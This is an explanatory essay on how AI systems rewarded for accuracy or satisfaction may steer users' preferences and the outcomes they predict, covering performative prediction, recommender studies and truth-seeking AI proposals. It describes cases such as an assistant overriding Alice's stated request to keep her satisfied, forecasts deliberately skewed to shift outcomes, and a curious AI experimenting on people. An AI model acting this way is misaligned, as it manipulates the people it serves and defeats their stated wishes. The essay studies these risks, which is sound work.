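# How an AI that optimises human values, or seeks truth, might change the values and facts it is meant to track

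## How an AI can succeed by changing what it is meant to serve

Developers build many artificial intelligence (AI) systems to give people what they want or to predict what will happen. A recommender system ranks videos or products by how likely a user is to choose them, a chatbot learns from people's ratings of its answers, and a forecasting model estimates who will repay a loan. Developers score each system against a target outside it, such as the user's choice, the rater's judgment or whether the borrower repays. The score can rise because the system fits the target better or because the system's output has changed the target. Several researchers therefore argue that an AI that serves human values well, or predicts the world accurately, may change the values and facts it is supposed to track, even if it does not malfunction and nobody intends harm.

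A person's values are what they care about, such as health, honesty or the good of their children. Preferences are narrower and rank options, as when somebody would rather have soup than a burger tonight. If a diner hears that the soup has gone off and orders the burger, their belief about the soup has changed, but their values haven't. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act as people want, but "what people want" can mean several things. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) repeats a list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that runs from instructions and expressed intentions, through the preferences that choices reveal, to well-being and values. An engineer has to pick something measurable, which tends to mean ratings or choices.

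That measurable thing enters the system as a reward, a number for each outcome. A policy is a rule that fixes what the system does in each situation, and optimisation is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. In reinforcement learning, the system searches by trial and error, shifting towards the actions that earned more reward. The usual theory assumes that the rule for assigning rewards does not change. Carroll and colleagues object that people's evaluations change, partly under the AI's influence, and they build models in which the reward changes too.

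### The argument in four premises

1. The measure of an AI's success refers to people's values, or to facts about the world.
2. Those values or facts respond to what the AI does.
3. Planning, or trial and error, can find changes in them that raise the measure.
4. Nothing in the measure counts those changes as failures.

Therefore optimisation will favour policies that change the values or the facts.

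Suppose a food-ordering assistant guesses each evening which of four dishes a user will order: burgers, soup, curry or pasta. It displays its guess at the top of the screen and earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The user likes all four equally and orders each a quarter of the time, so the assistant is right on 25% of evenings whatever it guesses. Suppose it then shows mostly burgers, and after some months exposure and habit lead the user to order burgers 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 10%. By guessing burgers every night, the assistant is now right on 70% of evenings. It scores higher because the user has become easier to predict. Its understanding of the user is no better, since it could have known the correct odds both before and after the change.

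Steering the user towards burgers does not lower the assistant's score at first, because burgers are as good a guess as any other while the user likes the dishes equally. The assistant also gets the same reward for steering as it would for understanding the user. Another assistant might reach 70% by learning that its user wants soup in cold weather and curry on Fridays, and a developer who looked only at the two scores could not tell which assistant had learned its user's tastes and which had changed them.

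The numbers are invented, and they describe what users order, not what they value. A user who orders burgers because they are at the top of the screen may like soup as much as before, in which case only a passing choice has changed. If the user has come to like burgers more, a taste has changed, which is a small change in values. The four premises leave open how deep the change goes, and much of the worry depends on that.

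Some ordinary AI systems are not rewarded for changing what they are meant to serve. Forecasting rain does not cause rain, so a weather model cannot make its forecasts come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a literature review, notes that feedback between model and world is less common in weather prediction than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis. A model that its developers train once on old records, and never score on anything its outputs have affected, may still change people, but training has not selected it for doing so. A designer can also subtract points for changing the user, but then needs a rule for which changes to penalise. Such a rule is awkward to write for a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot, because its purpose is to change its users.

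"Favour" in the conclusion means only that, of two policies that are otherwise alike, the one that changes people in the direction that is rewarded scores higher, so a thorough enough search will select it. This does not imply any intention to manipulate, and the effect could be small or large.

An AI's success can also be measured by satisfaction instead of accuracy, as in a case that Carroll and colleagues describe. Alice has health problems, and she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. However, its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health yields more satisfaction than repeatedly urging good habits. So it ignores her original request and supports her usual unhealthy eating. Alice ends up really satisfied and endorses what the assistant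 did, though the Alice who made the request might have found the outcome horrifying. The score measures only her later satisfaction, so it doesn't count the loss of her concern for her health. The assistant succeeded by making her easier to please, without anyone's guesses about her improving.

### Predictions that bring about their own data

In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict, as can happen whenever people base decisions on it. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an act instead of describing one, so that somebody who says "I promise" has thereby promised (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Economists and social scientists had studied the phenomenon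 long before. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, machine learning developed without taking it into account, and it tended to appear there as unexplained drift in the data.

A prediction can be self-fulfilling or self-negating. Fybish and Susnjak give an example of each from hospitals. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care, and the patient dies. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange extra follow-up care, and the patient stays well. Judged by accuracy alone, the first model would score better than the second, even though it may have caused a death and the second helped the patient.

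The formal definitions need three ingredients. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its predictions. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, a penalty for how badly the model predicts a data point $z$. Ordinary machine learning draws the data from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction each model induces a distribution of its own, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the probabilities of the various outcomes in a world where people live with that model. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

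$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The two ways of doing better correspond to the two places where $\theta$ appears on the right. Changing $\theta$ inside the loss fits the predictions to the data, while changing it inside $\mathcal{D}$ alters the data.

Two notions of a good model follow. A performatively stable model, $\theta_{PS}$, is the best predictor of the data that it induces itself:

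$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

If a developer deploys a performatively stable model, collects the resulting data and retrains on them, they get the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models, where each model is judged on the data its own deployment produces.

The dinner example shows how a stable model can differ from an optimal one. Suppose that displaying burgers every night pushes burger orders to 70%, while displaying soup every night pushes soup orders to only 40% and leaves the other dishes at 20% each. A model that always guesses soup is then stable, because soup is the best guess on the evenings the model has shaped, and retraining on recent orders will always return soup. It is not optimal, because it errs on 60% of evenings, while a model that always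 guesses burgers would err on 30%. More data from evenings when soup was displayed will not reveal this, so somebody has to try burgers or already know how the user would react.

An optimal model can also be unstable. Suppose a user who sees burgers at the top of the screen orders soup 40% of the time, burgers 30%, and curry and pasta 15% each, but orders all four equally often when any other dish is at the top. Burgers are the optimal prediction, since they are right 30% of the time and any other dish would be right 25% of the time. But the user orders soup most often when burgers are displayed, so a developer who retrained the model on those orders would switch to soup, and accuracy would fall to 25%. Kehrenberg and colleagues state the general result that neither property implies the other, although under certain assumptions a stable model is close to an optimal one.

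The survey also explains why the optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. When the loss and the population's response are smooth enough, repeated retraining settles on a stable model. Finding the optimum usually requires exploring how the world would respond to many different models. This difference is important to the argument about AI influence. Retraining fits the latest data and may change people in the process, as in the soup example, but it never compares the worlds that different models would create. A search for the optimum does compare them, so it can find any gain from making people easier to predict. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the set-up is a special case of reinforcement learning, in which the choice of model is the action and the risk serves as the reward, except that the world has no memory of earlier models. That simplification does not fit the dinner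 user, whose habits take months to form, or anyone else whose values change slowly.

Checking a predictor's accuracy will not necessarily reveal its influence on the outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that actively shape the data but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no feasible test could tell the two apart. The paper then considers whether such predictors are worth having.

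### Influence incentives and side effects

An AI may also change people when doing so doesn't improve its score. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's evaluations would have developed if the AI had done nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes the probabilities of the possible courses of those evaluations differ from that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for the objective influences the person. In the original dinner example, the user's orders stay at a quarter each if the assistant does nothing, and every policy with the highest long-run accuracy involves pushing burgers. The objective therefore creates an influence incentive, whatever the developers intended.

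A side effect is a change in people that does not help the AI achieve its objective. Suppose the user lets a second assistant choose dinner for them, and its developers reward it only for speed of delivery. The burger kitchen is next door, so the assistant orders burgers every night, and the user's taste shifts towards them. This shift does not increase the reward, because the food would arrive just as fast without it.

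Influence incentives and side effects overlap more than their names suggest. Every fastest policy in the delivery case sends burgers, so every best policy changes the user. By the definition just given, the objective therefore creates an influence incentive, even though the change itself earns no reward. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broader than earlier ones, which relied on causal diagrams. If all four kitchens were equally near, the assistant could rotate the dishes without losing speed, and the incentive would vanish, though the side effect might still occur if the assistant happened to settle on burgers. One can test whether a change earns reward by imagining that the person's values stay fixed while everything else proceeds as before, and checking whether the score would drop. It would fall back to 25% in the guessing case and stay the same in the delivery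 case.

Removing any reward the AI gets from changing people fixes the problem with the guessing assistant but not the one with the delivery assistant. Carroll and colleagues remark that it is quite easy to make a system influence people in a chosen way by rewarding it for doing so, but much harder to keep it from influencing them in unwanted ways as a side effect.

### Where the argument came from

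The best-known version of this argument is in Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). His example is the algorithms that select content on social media, which designers typically build to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, which would reward an algorithm for making users more extreme. He also blames such algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. That last claim needs evidence about real users, because reasoning from the objective can show which behaviour would be rewarded but not how far any actual system has changed its users.

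A second, broader form of the claim is that an AI that developers straightforwardly optimise to satisfy people's future preferences will try to influence those preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues, Russell among them, cite *Human Compatible* for this. The claim bears directly on Russell's own proposal for safe AI. He restates its three principles in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. This is a form of value learning, in which an AI has to find out what people value and act on its best current estimate. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to watch people and ask them what they want, but it does not by itself rule out that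 the machine could realise their preferences more fully by changing them. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of *Human Compatible*, lists this among the difficulties that Russell takes up.

An AI rewarded for predicting a person accurately might push them in a different direction from one rewarded for satisfying them, because being predictable is different from being easy to satisfy. Someone who orders a burger every night and always complains about it is easy to predict but impossible to please, while someone who enjoys whatever they are served may be very hard to predict. An assistant that faithfully serves what a person wanted at the outset might also stop them from ever wanting anything else.

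Writers who accept the four premises also disagree about what drives the influence. Some trace it to the pursuit of accuracy. Others trace it to reward that the system adds up over many future steps, so that an early effort to change somebody can bring more reward later. Still others expect it even from an AI with the right goal, because that goal may leave open which values people will come to hold. Writers also dispute whether anyone can tell permissible influence from impermissible influence. Parents, teachers and friends change what people care about all the time, and most people are later glad of at least some of that influence, as Alice was of her assistant's.

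## The view that the pursuit of accuracy makes people more predictable

The alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues in a sequence of online posts, *The Value Change Problem*, that AI systems able to affect what they predict will tend to simplify people's values. She starts from the point that nobody can spell out in advance everything they want in every situation, so an assistant has to guess. Like the dinner assistant, it can raise its score by making the person easier to guess, and someone with a few steady tastes is easier to guess than someone who likes to explore. In her example, the user ends up always asking for burger and fries and stops being curious about unfamiliar dishes.

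This can happen without malice. Ammann thinks recommender systems already show the effect, citing their popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular. More capable systems would also affect advertising, news, politics and private relationships, where she expects the same pressure towards values that are simpler, more alike or more polarised. She considers such change illegitimate, roughly because the people it affects have little power to direct or correct it.

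### Fitting people and steering them

Ammann takes her main concept from Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*. They wanted a measure of the power of digital platforms that competition authorities could use without first having to define a market. Performative power is the largest average change that a firm could cause in its users by any action open to it:

$$P = \sup_{a}\ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[d\left(x_i, x_i^{a}\right)\right]$$

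Here $n$ is the number of users, and $a$ is any action the firm could take, such as deploying a new ranking model. The data $x_i$ describe user $i$ now, and $x_i^{a}$ would describe the same user if the firm took action $a$. The investigator chooses the distance $d$, which determines the kind of change being measured, such as a change in hours spent watching radical videos.

In the dinner example, suppose the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the four dishes' shares of orders. Displaying burgers every night moves burgers from 25% to 70% and each other dish from 25% to 10%, a distance of 0.45 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.90. Displaying soup gives a distance of only 0.30. If no other display produces a larger distance than burgers, the assistant's performative power over this user is 0.90. This figure is computed from orders, so it does not show whether the user's tastes have changed.

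Hardt and colleagues also split a new model's performative risk into two parts. Write $\phi$ for the model now in use, $\theta$ for its replacement, and $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ for the expected loss of $\theta$ on data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \left[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\right]$$

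The term outside the brackets is the new model's error on people as they are now, and lowering it is learning. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by people responding to the new model, and lowering it is steering. The assistant that always guesses burgers would be wrong on 75% of evenings with the user as they were, but is wrong on 30% once the habit has formed, so its sum is 0.75 + (0.30 − 0.75). The sum for the assistant that learned about cold weather and Fridays is 0.30 + 0. Both end at 0.30, but a developer can tell them apart by testing each one on orders from before its release.

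Hardt and colleagues distinguish two ways for a firm to choose a model. In ex-ante optimisation, the firm trains on data it has already collected. In ex-post optimisation, it picks the model that does best after release, which it can find through randomised experiments or by modelling how people will respond. They prove that the extra risk from using ex-ante optimisation is at most $4 L_z P$, where $L_z$ limits how sharply the loss can change as the data change and $P$ is the firm's performative power. A firm with almost no performative power therefore gains almost nothing by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken such a firm to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market price, and a firm with a lot of performative power to a price maker.

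In a simplified market model, a firm's power to steer users is greatest when it is a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user. That power falls when users can go elsewhere, and it is zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. But people still respond to predictions even when no single firm has a reason to steer them. As the number of firms in a market grows, their predictors approach a performatively stable model, one that predicts well the people whom all the firms together have shaped.

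A model that learns only from past records gets no reward for steering outcomes, but Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) lists several ways the incentive might still arise. A model might choose its forecast by searching for the one with the highest expected score. Competition between firms, or between versions of a model, might favour the versions that happen to steer. A model trained on past records might apply what it learned in a setting where its forecasts do have effects. Developers might also build powerful models by some method other than the usual small corrections to error.

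### Why certainty pays

The incentive is easiest to see with the quadratic score, also known as the Brier score. A forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and pays a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if it happens and $p^2$ if it does not. If the event's true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and an honest, well-informed forecaster brings it to zero by reporting $p = q$. The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, is the uncertainty of the event itself. It is 0.25 when $q$ is 0.5, 0.09 when $q$ is 0.9 and about 0.01 when $q$ is 0.99. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten, can improve only if the event becomes more certain. If the event's probability rises from 50% to 90%, the penalty falls by almost two thirds.

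An AI scored on accuracy does as well with a 10% chance as with a 90% chance, so it makes no difference in which direction people become more predictable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) imagines a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, readers respond in such a way that publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make the chance of a run match it, so all three forecasts are honest. Their expected penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the AI scores as well when the bank is in serious trouble as when it is safe.

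The best-scoring forecast may also be dishonest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a true probability that moves part of the way towards whatever the forecaster announces. If an event has a 60% chance and that chance moves two fifths of the way towards the forecast, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24. The best forecast is 80%, which raises the chance to 68% and lowers the penalty only slightly, to 0.232, even though the forecast is 12 points too high. The incentive to misreport grows quickly with the forecaster's influence. If the chance moves half of the way, the best forecast is 100%, which raises the chance to 80% and lowers the penalty to 0.20.

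### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin applies the argument to a proposal in medicine. Doctors ought to treat patients as the patients would wish, but incapacitated patients cannot say what they want, most have left no written directive, and the relatives who speak for them often guess wrong. Some researchers therefore suggest training a model, called a patient preference predictor, to predict what these patients would want. In *Predicting and Preferring*, Sharadin imagines a hospital whose model, Happy Patient, has predicted that a certain patient prefers radiation to an equally effective surgery. The patient actually prefers surgery. The doctor complains that the patient is ruining the model's accuracy score, and tries to change the patient's mind with statistics on deaths in surgery and gruesome pictures.

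Sharadin argues that we should not accept a model that shifts patients' preferences to make its predictions accurate, just as nobody would accept this from a doctor. Training for accuracy rewards a correct prediction however it came to be correct. Telling people that they prefer something can make them prefer it, partly through the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. Sharadin accepts that a predictor people use will sometimes shift their preferences, and objects only to shifting them as a means to accuracy. A hospital can remove its doctors' incentive to do this by making sure that they gain nothing from the model's score. For a trained model, developers would have to show that its training gives it no incentive to shape preferences, and Sharadin finds no proposal in the machine-learning literature for establishing when that is so. Until they can show this,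 he thinks ethics boards should block research with these models on patients, and hospitals should not use them.

The case has a gap, because an unconscious patient cannot read a prediction and so cannot be swayed by one. The model could only influence people who can still respond, such as the volunteers whose answers train it, or patients who see its forecast before they lose capacity. Developers could provide much of the assurance by training the model once on stored answers and never scoring it on people who have seen its output, but Hudson's worry about habits that carry over into new settings would remain. Hudson's remedy is to have several predictors compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game, which in theory removes the incentive to influence people.

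### Does accuracy really favour predictable people?

The most probing reply to Ammann was a comment under her post by Micah Carroll, who led the work on changing rewards described earlier and a 2022 paper on how recommenders shift their users' preferences. He accepts that AI systems may change people's values but disputes that they will make people more predictable.

Carroll points out that any system that maximises a reward has an incentive to move people to wherever that reward is highest, and they might be less predictable there. An assistant rewarded for satisfaction, for example, has an incentive to produce the unpredictable diner who enjoys whatever arrives. Carroll adds that most recommenders look only one step ahead. They pick the item most likely to be clicked now, and clickbait may get that click while making the user harder to predict next week. Recommendations often grow more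 alike under such systems, but he classes this as a side effect, just as television changed how people spent their time without being designed to. He thinks the influence that worries most people comes from systems whose reward adds up over many steps.

He also objects that the concept of performative power emphasises firms, which makes the problem look like a matter of companies choosing profit over their users. He thinks a wholly benevolent company would face the same problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in a person's values are acceptable, and an AI that optimises a faulty specification will exploit its faults.

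Ammann largely agreed. She answered that the pressure towards predictability comes from performative prediction combined with its economic setting, since firms can turn predictable behaviour into revenue. Whether an influence is a side effect or incentivised depends on which optimiser one considers. A recommender may look one step ahead while the company running it looks further, and if AI comes to run much of the economy, the economy as a whole might steer people without any single system planning it. The economic origin of the pressure did little to reassure her, because she doubts that anyone can reliably keep AI out of commercial use.

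Her point about boundaries seems right. Hardt and colleagues count randomised testing as ex-post optimisation, so a company that releases whichever version did best in a test is selecting for effects on people, however short-sighted each version is. But such a company selects for watch time or revenue, and would select for predictability only if it increased one of those. Her reply therefore gives up the claim that accuracy alone makes people more predictable and relies on a claim about what is profitable.

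### What recommenders do to viewing and listening

A recent field experiment complicates Ammann's evidence from existing systems, which is popularity bias. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) followed 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for one group and kept improving it for the other. Subscribers with the improved version watched more and relied more on recommendations. Their viewing shifted from the biggest hits towards a larger number of moderately popular titles, while the most obscure titles hardly gained.

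They attribute popularity bias to a recommender falling back on hits when it has too little data to tell who would enjoy something less famous. On that account, the bias is a failure to fit people and shrinks as accuracy improves, but Ammann's use of it requires the opposite. They all worked for Netflix, and they compared a newer recommender with an older one, but not with having no recommender. Their model also treats each viewer's tastes as given and adds a fixed bonus for whatever the system recommends, so it cannot capture a change of taste.

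*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), also about Netflix, estimates that recommending titles at random would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase the variety of what people watch. It also reports that showing a title to the average user triples the chance that they will watch it, which suggests considerable performative power, at least over that evening's viewing. The paper treats variety as a sign that subscribers will be satisfied and stay. If that is correct, a subscription service may have a commercial reason to avoid narrowing what people watch, though a site funded by advertising may not.

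"Narrowing" can mean that each person consumes a smaller range of things, or that different people consume the same things. Only the first directly makes people easier to predict for a system that tailors its guesses to each person. A listener who plays one obscure band all day is easy to predict but has unusual taste. One kind of narrowing can increase while the other decreases, even within one experiment. Holtz and colleagues (2020) compared personalised recommendations with recommendations that were the same for everyone. Aridor and colleagues cite this study as finding that personalisation spread total consumption over more products, while Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, cite it as finding that the diversity of listening fell.

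Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the longer-run effects of recommenders. They took the real purchase histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm, then simulated these people's later choices. With a set probability, the adoption rate, a simulated person took an item from the recommender's list, and otherwise they chose for themselves. The recommender periodically retrained on the results. At the end of a run, people who had followed recommendations more often appeared to consume more varied things. But within each run, each person's variety steadily fell, with every recommender and on both datasets.

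This looks like good evidence for Ammann's view, but some of the decline in variety may come from the simulated people. When they choose on their own, 40% of the items they consider are ones they have already chosen often, and another 40% are the most popular items overall. The adoption rate mainly affected the level of variety rather than how it changed over time, which is odd if the recommender drives the decline.

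### What chat assistants do to writing and ideas

Evidence of convergence is more consistent for writing, though it comes from tools that developers do not usually train to predict their users. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), people who could use ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone or with a model, and the essays written with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback, had less variety in vocabulary and content. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found the same for brainstorming with ChatGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, reviews this work and concludes that controlled studies give "partial support" to the claim that language models make writing more homogeneous.

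*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports, from three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024), that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety of meaning to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did. That comparison sets people against a model working alone, so it doesn't show what happens to people who use one. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) makes the same criticism of most of the research. In the largest analysis, covering 880,000 texts, Sourati and colleagues found that language models made the texts simpler and more uniform but left their core content the same, which is a change of style and quite different from a change in what people care about.

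Uniform writing may have wording that is easier to guess but authors who are harder to identify. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a measure of the second effect, the "idiolect erasure rate". A program learns to recognise authors from their own messages, then tries again after an AI assistant has rewritten them. The rate is the drop in the program's accuracy, in percentage points. Where it is high, a system meant to learn about its users individually would be worse off.

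A shared assistant can make what people produce more alike even when nothing rewards it for doing so, because many people get suggestions from the same source. If so, the effect should depend heavily on which part of the work the assistant does. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) observes that earlier studies rarely varied this. A preregistered experiment, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), did vary it, in a task where people invented metaphors. It measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the average of the others written under the same conditions. Help with finding ideas made the metaphors more alike, and the loss of variety was concentrated at that stage. When people came up with the ideas themselves and the AI helped at other stages, groups of writers with different language backgrounds kept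 their advantage in variety.

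## Whether a truth-seeking AI would leave the world as it finds it

Some people think a powerful AI would be safest if it cared only about the truth. Elon Musk hopes for an AI too curious about humanity to harm it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes for one that understands the world and has no preference about what happens in it. Supporters of the idea mean something other than a high accuracy score, since the dinner assistant became more accurate by changing its user.

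### The case for truth-seeking

Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, and its website gave the goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe". Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"* quotes him calling this the best thing he could come up with for AI safety. He reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would side with people because humanity is "much more interesting than not-humanity". In a later video, from his time as an adviser to President Trump, he called maximal truth-seeking important for understanding the universe, according to PolitiQuote's automatic transcript, *The goal with XAI is to have a maximally truth seeking AI*.

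Musk also rejected the alternative of writing morality into an AI, because programmers would have to decide whose morality to use and because he feared that an AI taught to be good could become the opposite. A truth-seeking AI seems to avoid both problems, as well as what happened to Alice, because an AI that isn't trying to satisfy people gains nothing by making them easier to satisfy.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from a different worry, that AI systems may acquire goals their developers never chose. Language models learn from text written by people with goals, and developers then reward the models for answers that human raters like. Both steps may teach a model to steer events. The paper's proposed Scientist AI would be built around a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. The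 Predictor could forecast what a liar would do without lying itself, and it would have no preference about which of its forecasts came true.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is LawZero's non-technical account of the AI system it is building. It compares the system to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree. The paper treats agency as depending on how many actions a system has available, how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, and how intelligent it is. The aim is a highly intelligent system with few available actions and almost no preferences.

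Musk's curious AI and Bengio's Scientist AI would behave differently if two theories fit every past observation equally well. Fornasiere and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to average over both without trying to find out which is right, since it would have no drive to do so. The curious AI would have a reason to run an experiment that decides between them, and that experiment might involve people.

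### What a curious AI might do with people

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He sympathises with the wish not to build one group's morality into an AI, but thinks that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous and that nobody knows how to build one.

Being interested in something does not imply caring about it. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research rarely benefits the flies. An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or arrange for half of humanity to flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Even if it found flourishing interesting, it might lose interest once it had nothing more to learn. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments. Leaving society intact is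 also not obviously the most efficient way to study it, since an AI could dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest.

His other objection concerns training. Developers can reward an AI for behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. One is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, giving more weight to atoms that people find interesting. An AI with this goal might uncover Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune, so it would appear curious. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could be certain of every fact about an empty one. An AI that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because they would complicate its task. An AI whose curiosity followed a mathematical measure of complexity might prefer random noise to people.

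An AI that emptied the solar system would be using the dinner assistant's strategy on a huge scale, perfecting its knowledge by removing what there was to know. An AI that preferred noise would instead make the world harder to predict. So knowing that an AI is "curious" does not tell us even whether it would make the world more or less predictable. These are thought experiments, and Alexander calls them a bit overdramatic. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to try being curious and then tell it to stop.

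One could defend Musk by saying that an AI that emptied the solar system to know all about it wouldn't really be seeking the truth. That defence requires an account of how seeking the truth differs from merely ending up with true beliefs.

### Discovering truths and creating them

In *Interventions in inquiry*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr (2025) argues against the view that inquiry aims at accurate beliefs, and that the best thing for an inquirer to do is therefore whatever will make their later beliefs most accurate. She imagines a biologist who has found an isolated ecosystem full of peculiar plants and fungi. Much of its future will remain uncertain if the biologist only watches it, but if the biologist burns it to ash, it will stay ash and the biologist's predictions about it will all be right. The view therefore implies that the biologist should burn it, which Carr thinks is plainly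 false.

Her diagnosis is that people can come to have true beliefs either by discovering truths or by creating them, and only discovery is good inquiry. A believer can make a belief match the world by changing either the belief or the world, and a measure of accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

One objection is that the fire destroys knowledge too, since the biologist will never learn how the ecosystem would have developed. In response, Carr supposes the ecosystem is so complex that observers would miss most of what happened in it, and that its unpredictable life would continue long after they died. They could then hope to gain less accuracy by watching than they would be sure to gain by burning it. Another objection is that watching could reveal general laws of biology, which matter more than facts about one patch of fungus. To meet this, Carr adds many similar ecosystems that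 would reveal the same laws. These changes may make burning seem a less serious loss, but the view she opposes requires the biologist to burn the ecosystem, so she needs to show only that the biologist may refrain.

Another of her cases involves a couple who defer to each other too much. One wonders what the other would like for dinner. Asking "What would you like?" may or may not reveal the answer. Asking "Would you like dumplings?" will probably lead the partner to infer that the speaker wants dumplings, and so to want them too. The second question leads to a more accurate belief about the partner's preference because it creates that preference.

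Carr calls an act an intervention into a question if it changes the objective chances of the possible answers, compared with some assumed status quo. Someone who wonders what a cat will do if they put a finger in its mouth while it yawns can find out by doing it. The act is an intervention into whether the cat gets a finger in its mouth, but not into how the cat would respond to one. In the same way, ordinary experiments are not interventions into the questions they are meant to answer.

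She also describes an urn of white and blue balls. Suppose it holds five of each, and somebody scores a forecaster on predicting the colour of each draw, returning the ball each time. After watching a thousand draws, the forecaster knows the mixture almost exactly and says 50% every time, but still has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, which more watching cannot lower. If the forecaster pours blue dye into the urn, the penalty falls to zero. A forecaster who wanted only the score would not care that the balls were blue because of the dye, but someone who wanted to know what was in the urn would be dismayed.

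Carr sketches a rule for inquiry that respects this difference, without committing to it. The rule counts accuracy only about matters that none of the inquirer's available actions could influence. For everything else, it is worth learning how the answer depends on what the inquirer does, such as whether a ball would have been blue without the dye. An awkward consequence is that learning the answer to one's own question often has no immediate value for the inquiry.

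This gives Musk's defender a definition, since a truth-seeker in Carr's sense would not empty the solar system to learn its contents. But this definition does not rule out experiments on people. Alexander's AI uses a control group to discover what suffering does, and Carr herself mentions animal research as a case where the values of inquiry conflict with moral ones. Rewarding accuracy alone would not produce a truth-seeker of this kind either, as the example of the dinner assistant showed.

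### The dark room

Karl Friston's free-energy principle in neuroscience raises a problem similar to that of the burnt ecosystem. According to the principle, living things perceive and act so as to keep their surprise low. Surprise here means $-\ln p(s \mid m)$, which is large when the sensations $s$ are improbable according to the creature's own model $m$ of the world. A creature can lower it by improving the model or by acting so that its sensations match the model. Critics asked why, in that case, animals do not find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen to them.

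Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on a creature's model, so only a creature adapted to dark rooms would find one unsurprising. Evolution has given people and most animals models in which they eat, move about and see things. Someone who stays in a dark room will soon be hungry, which is very surprising for a creature that expects to be fed.

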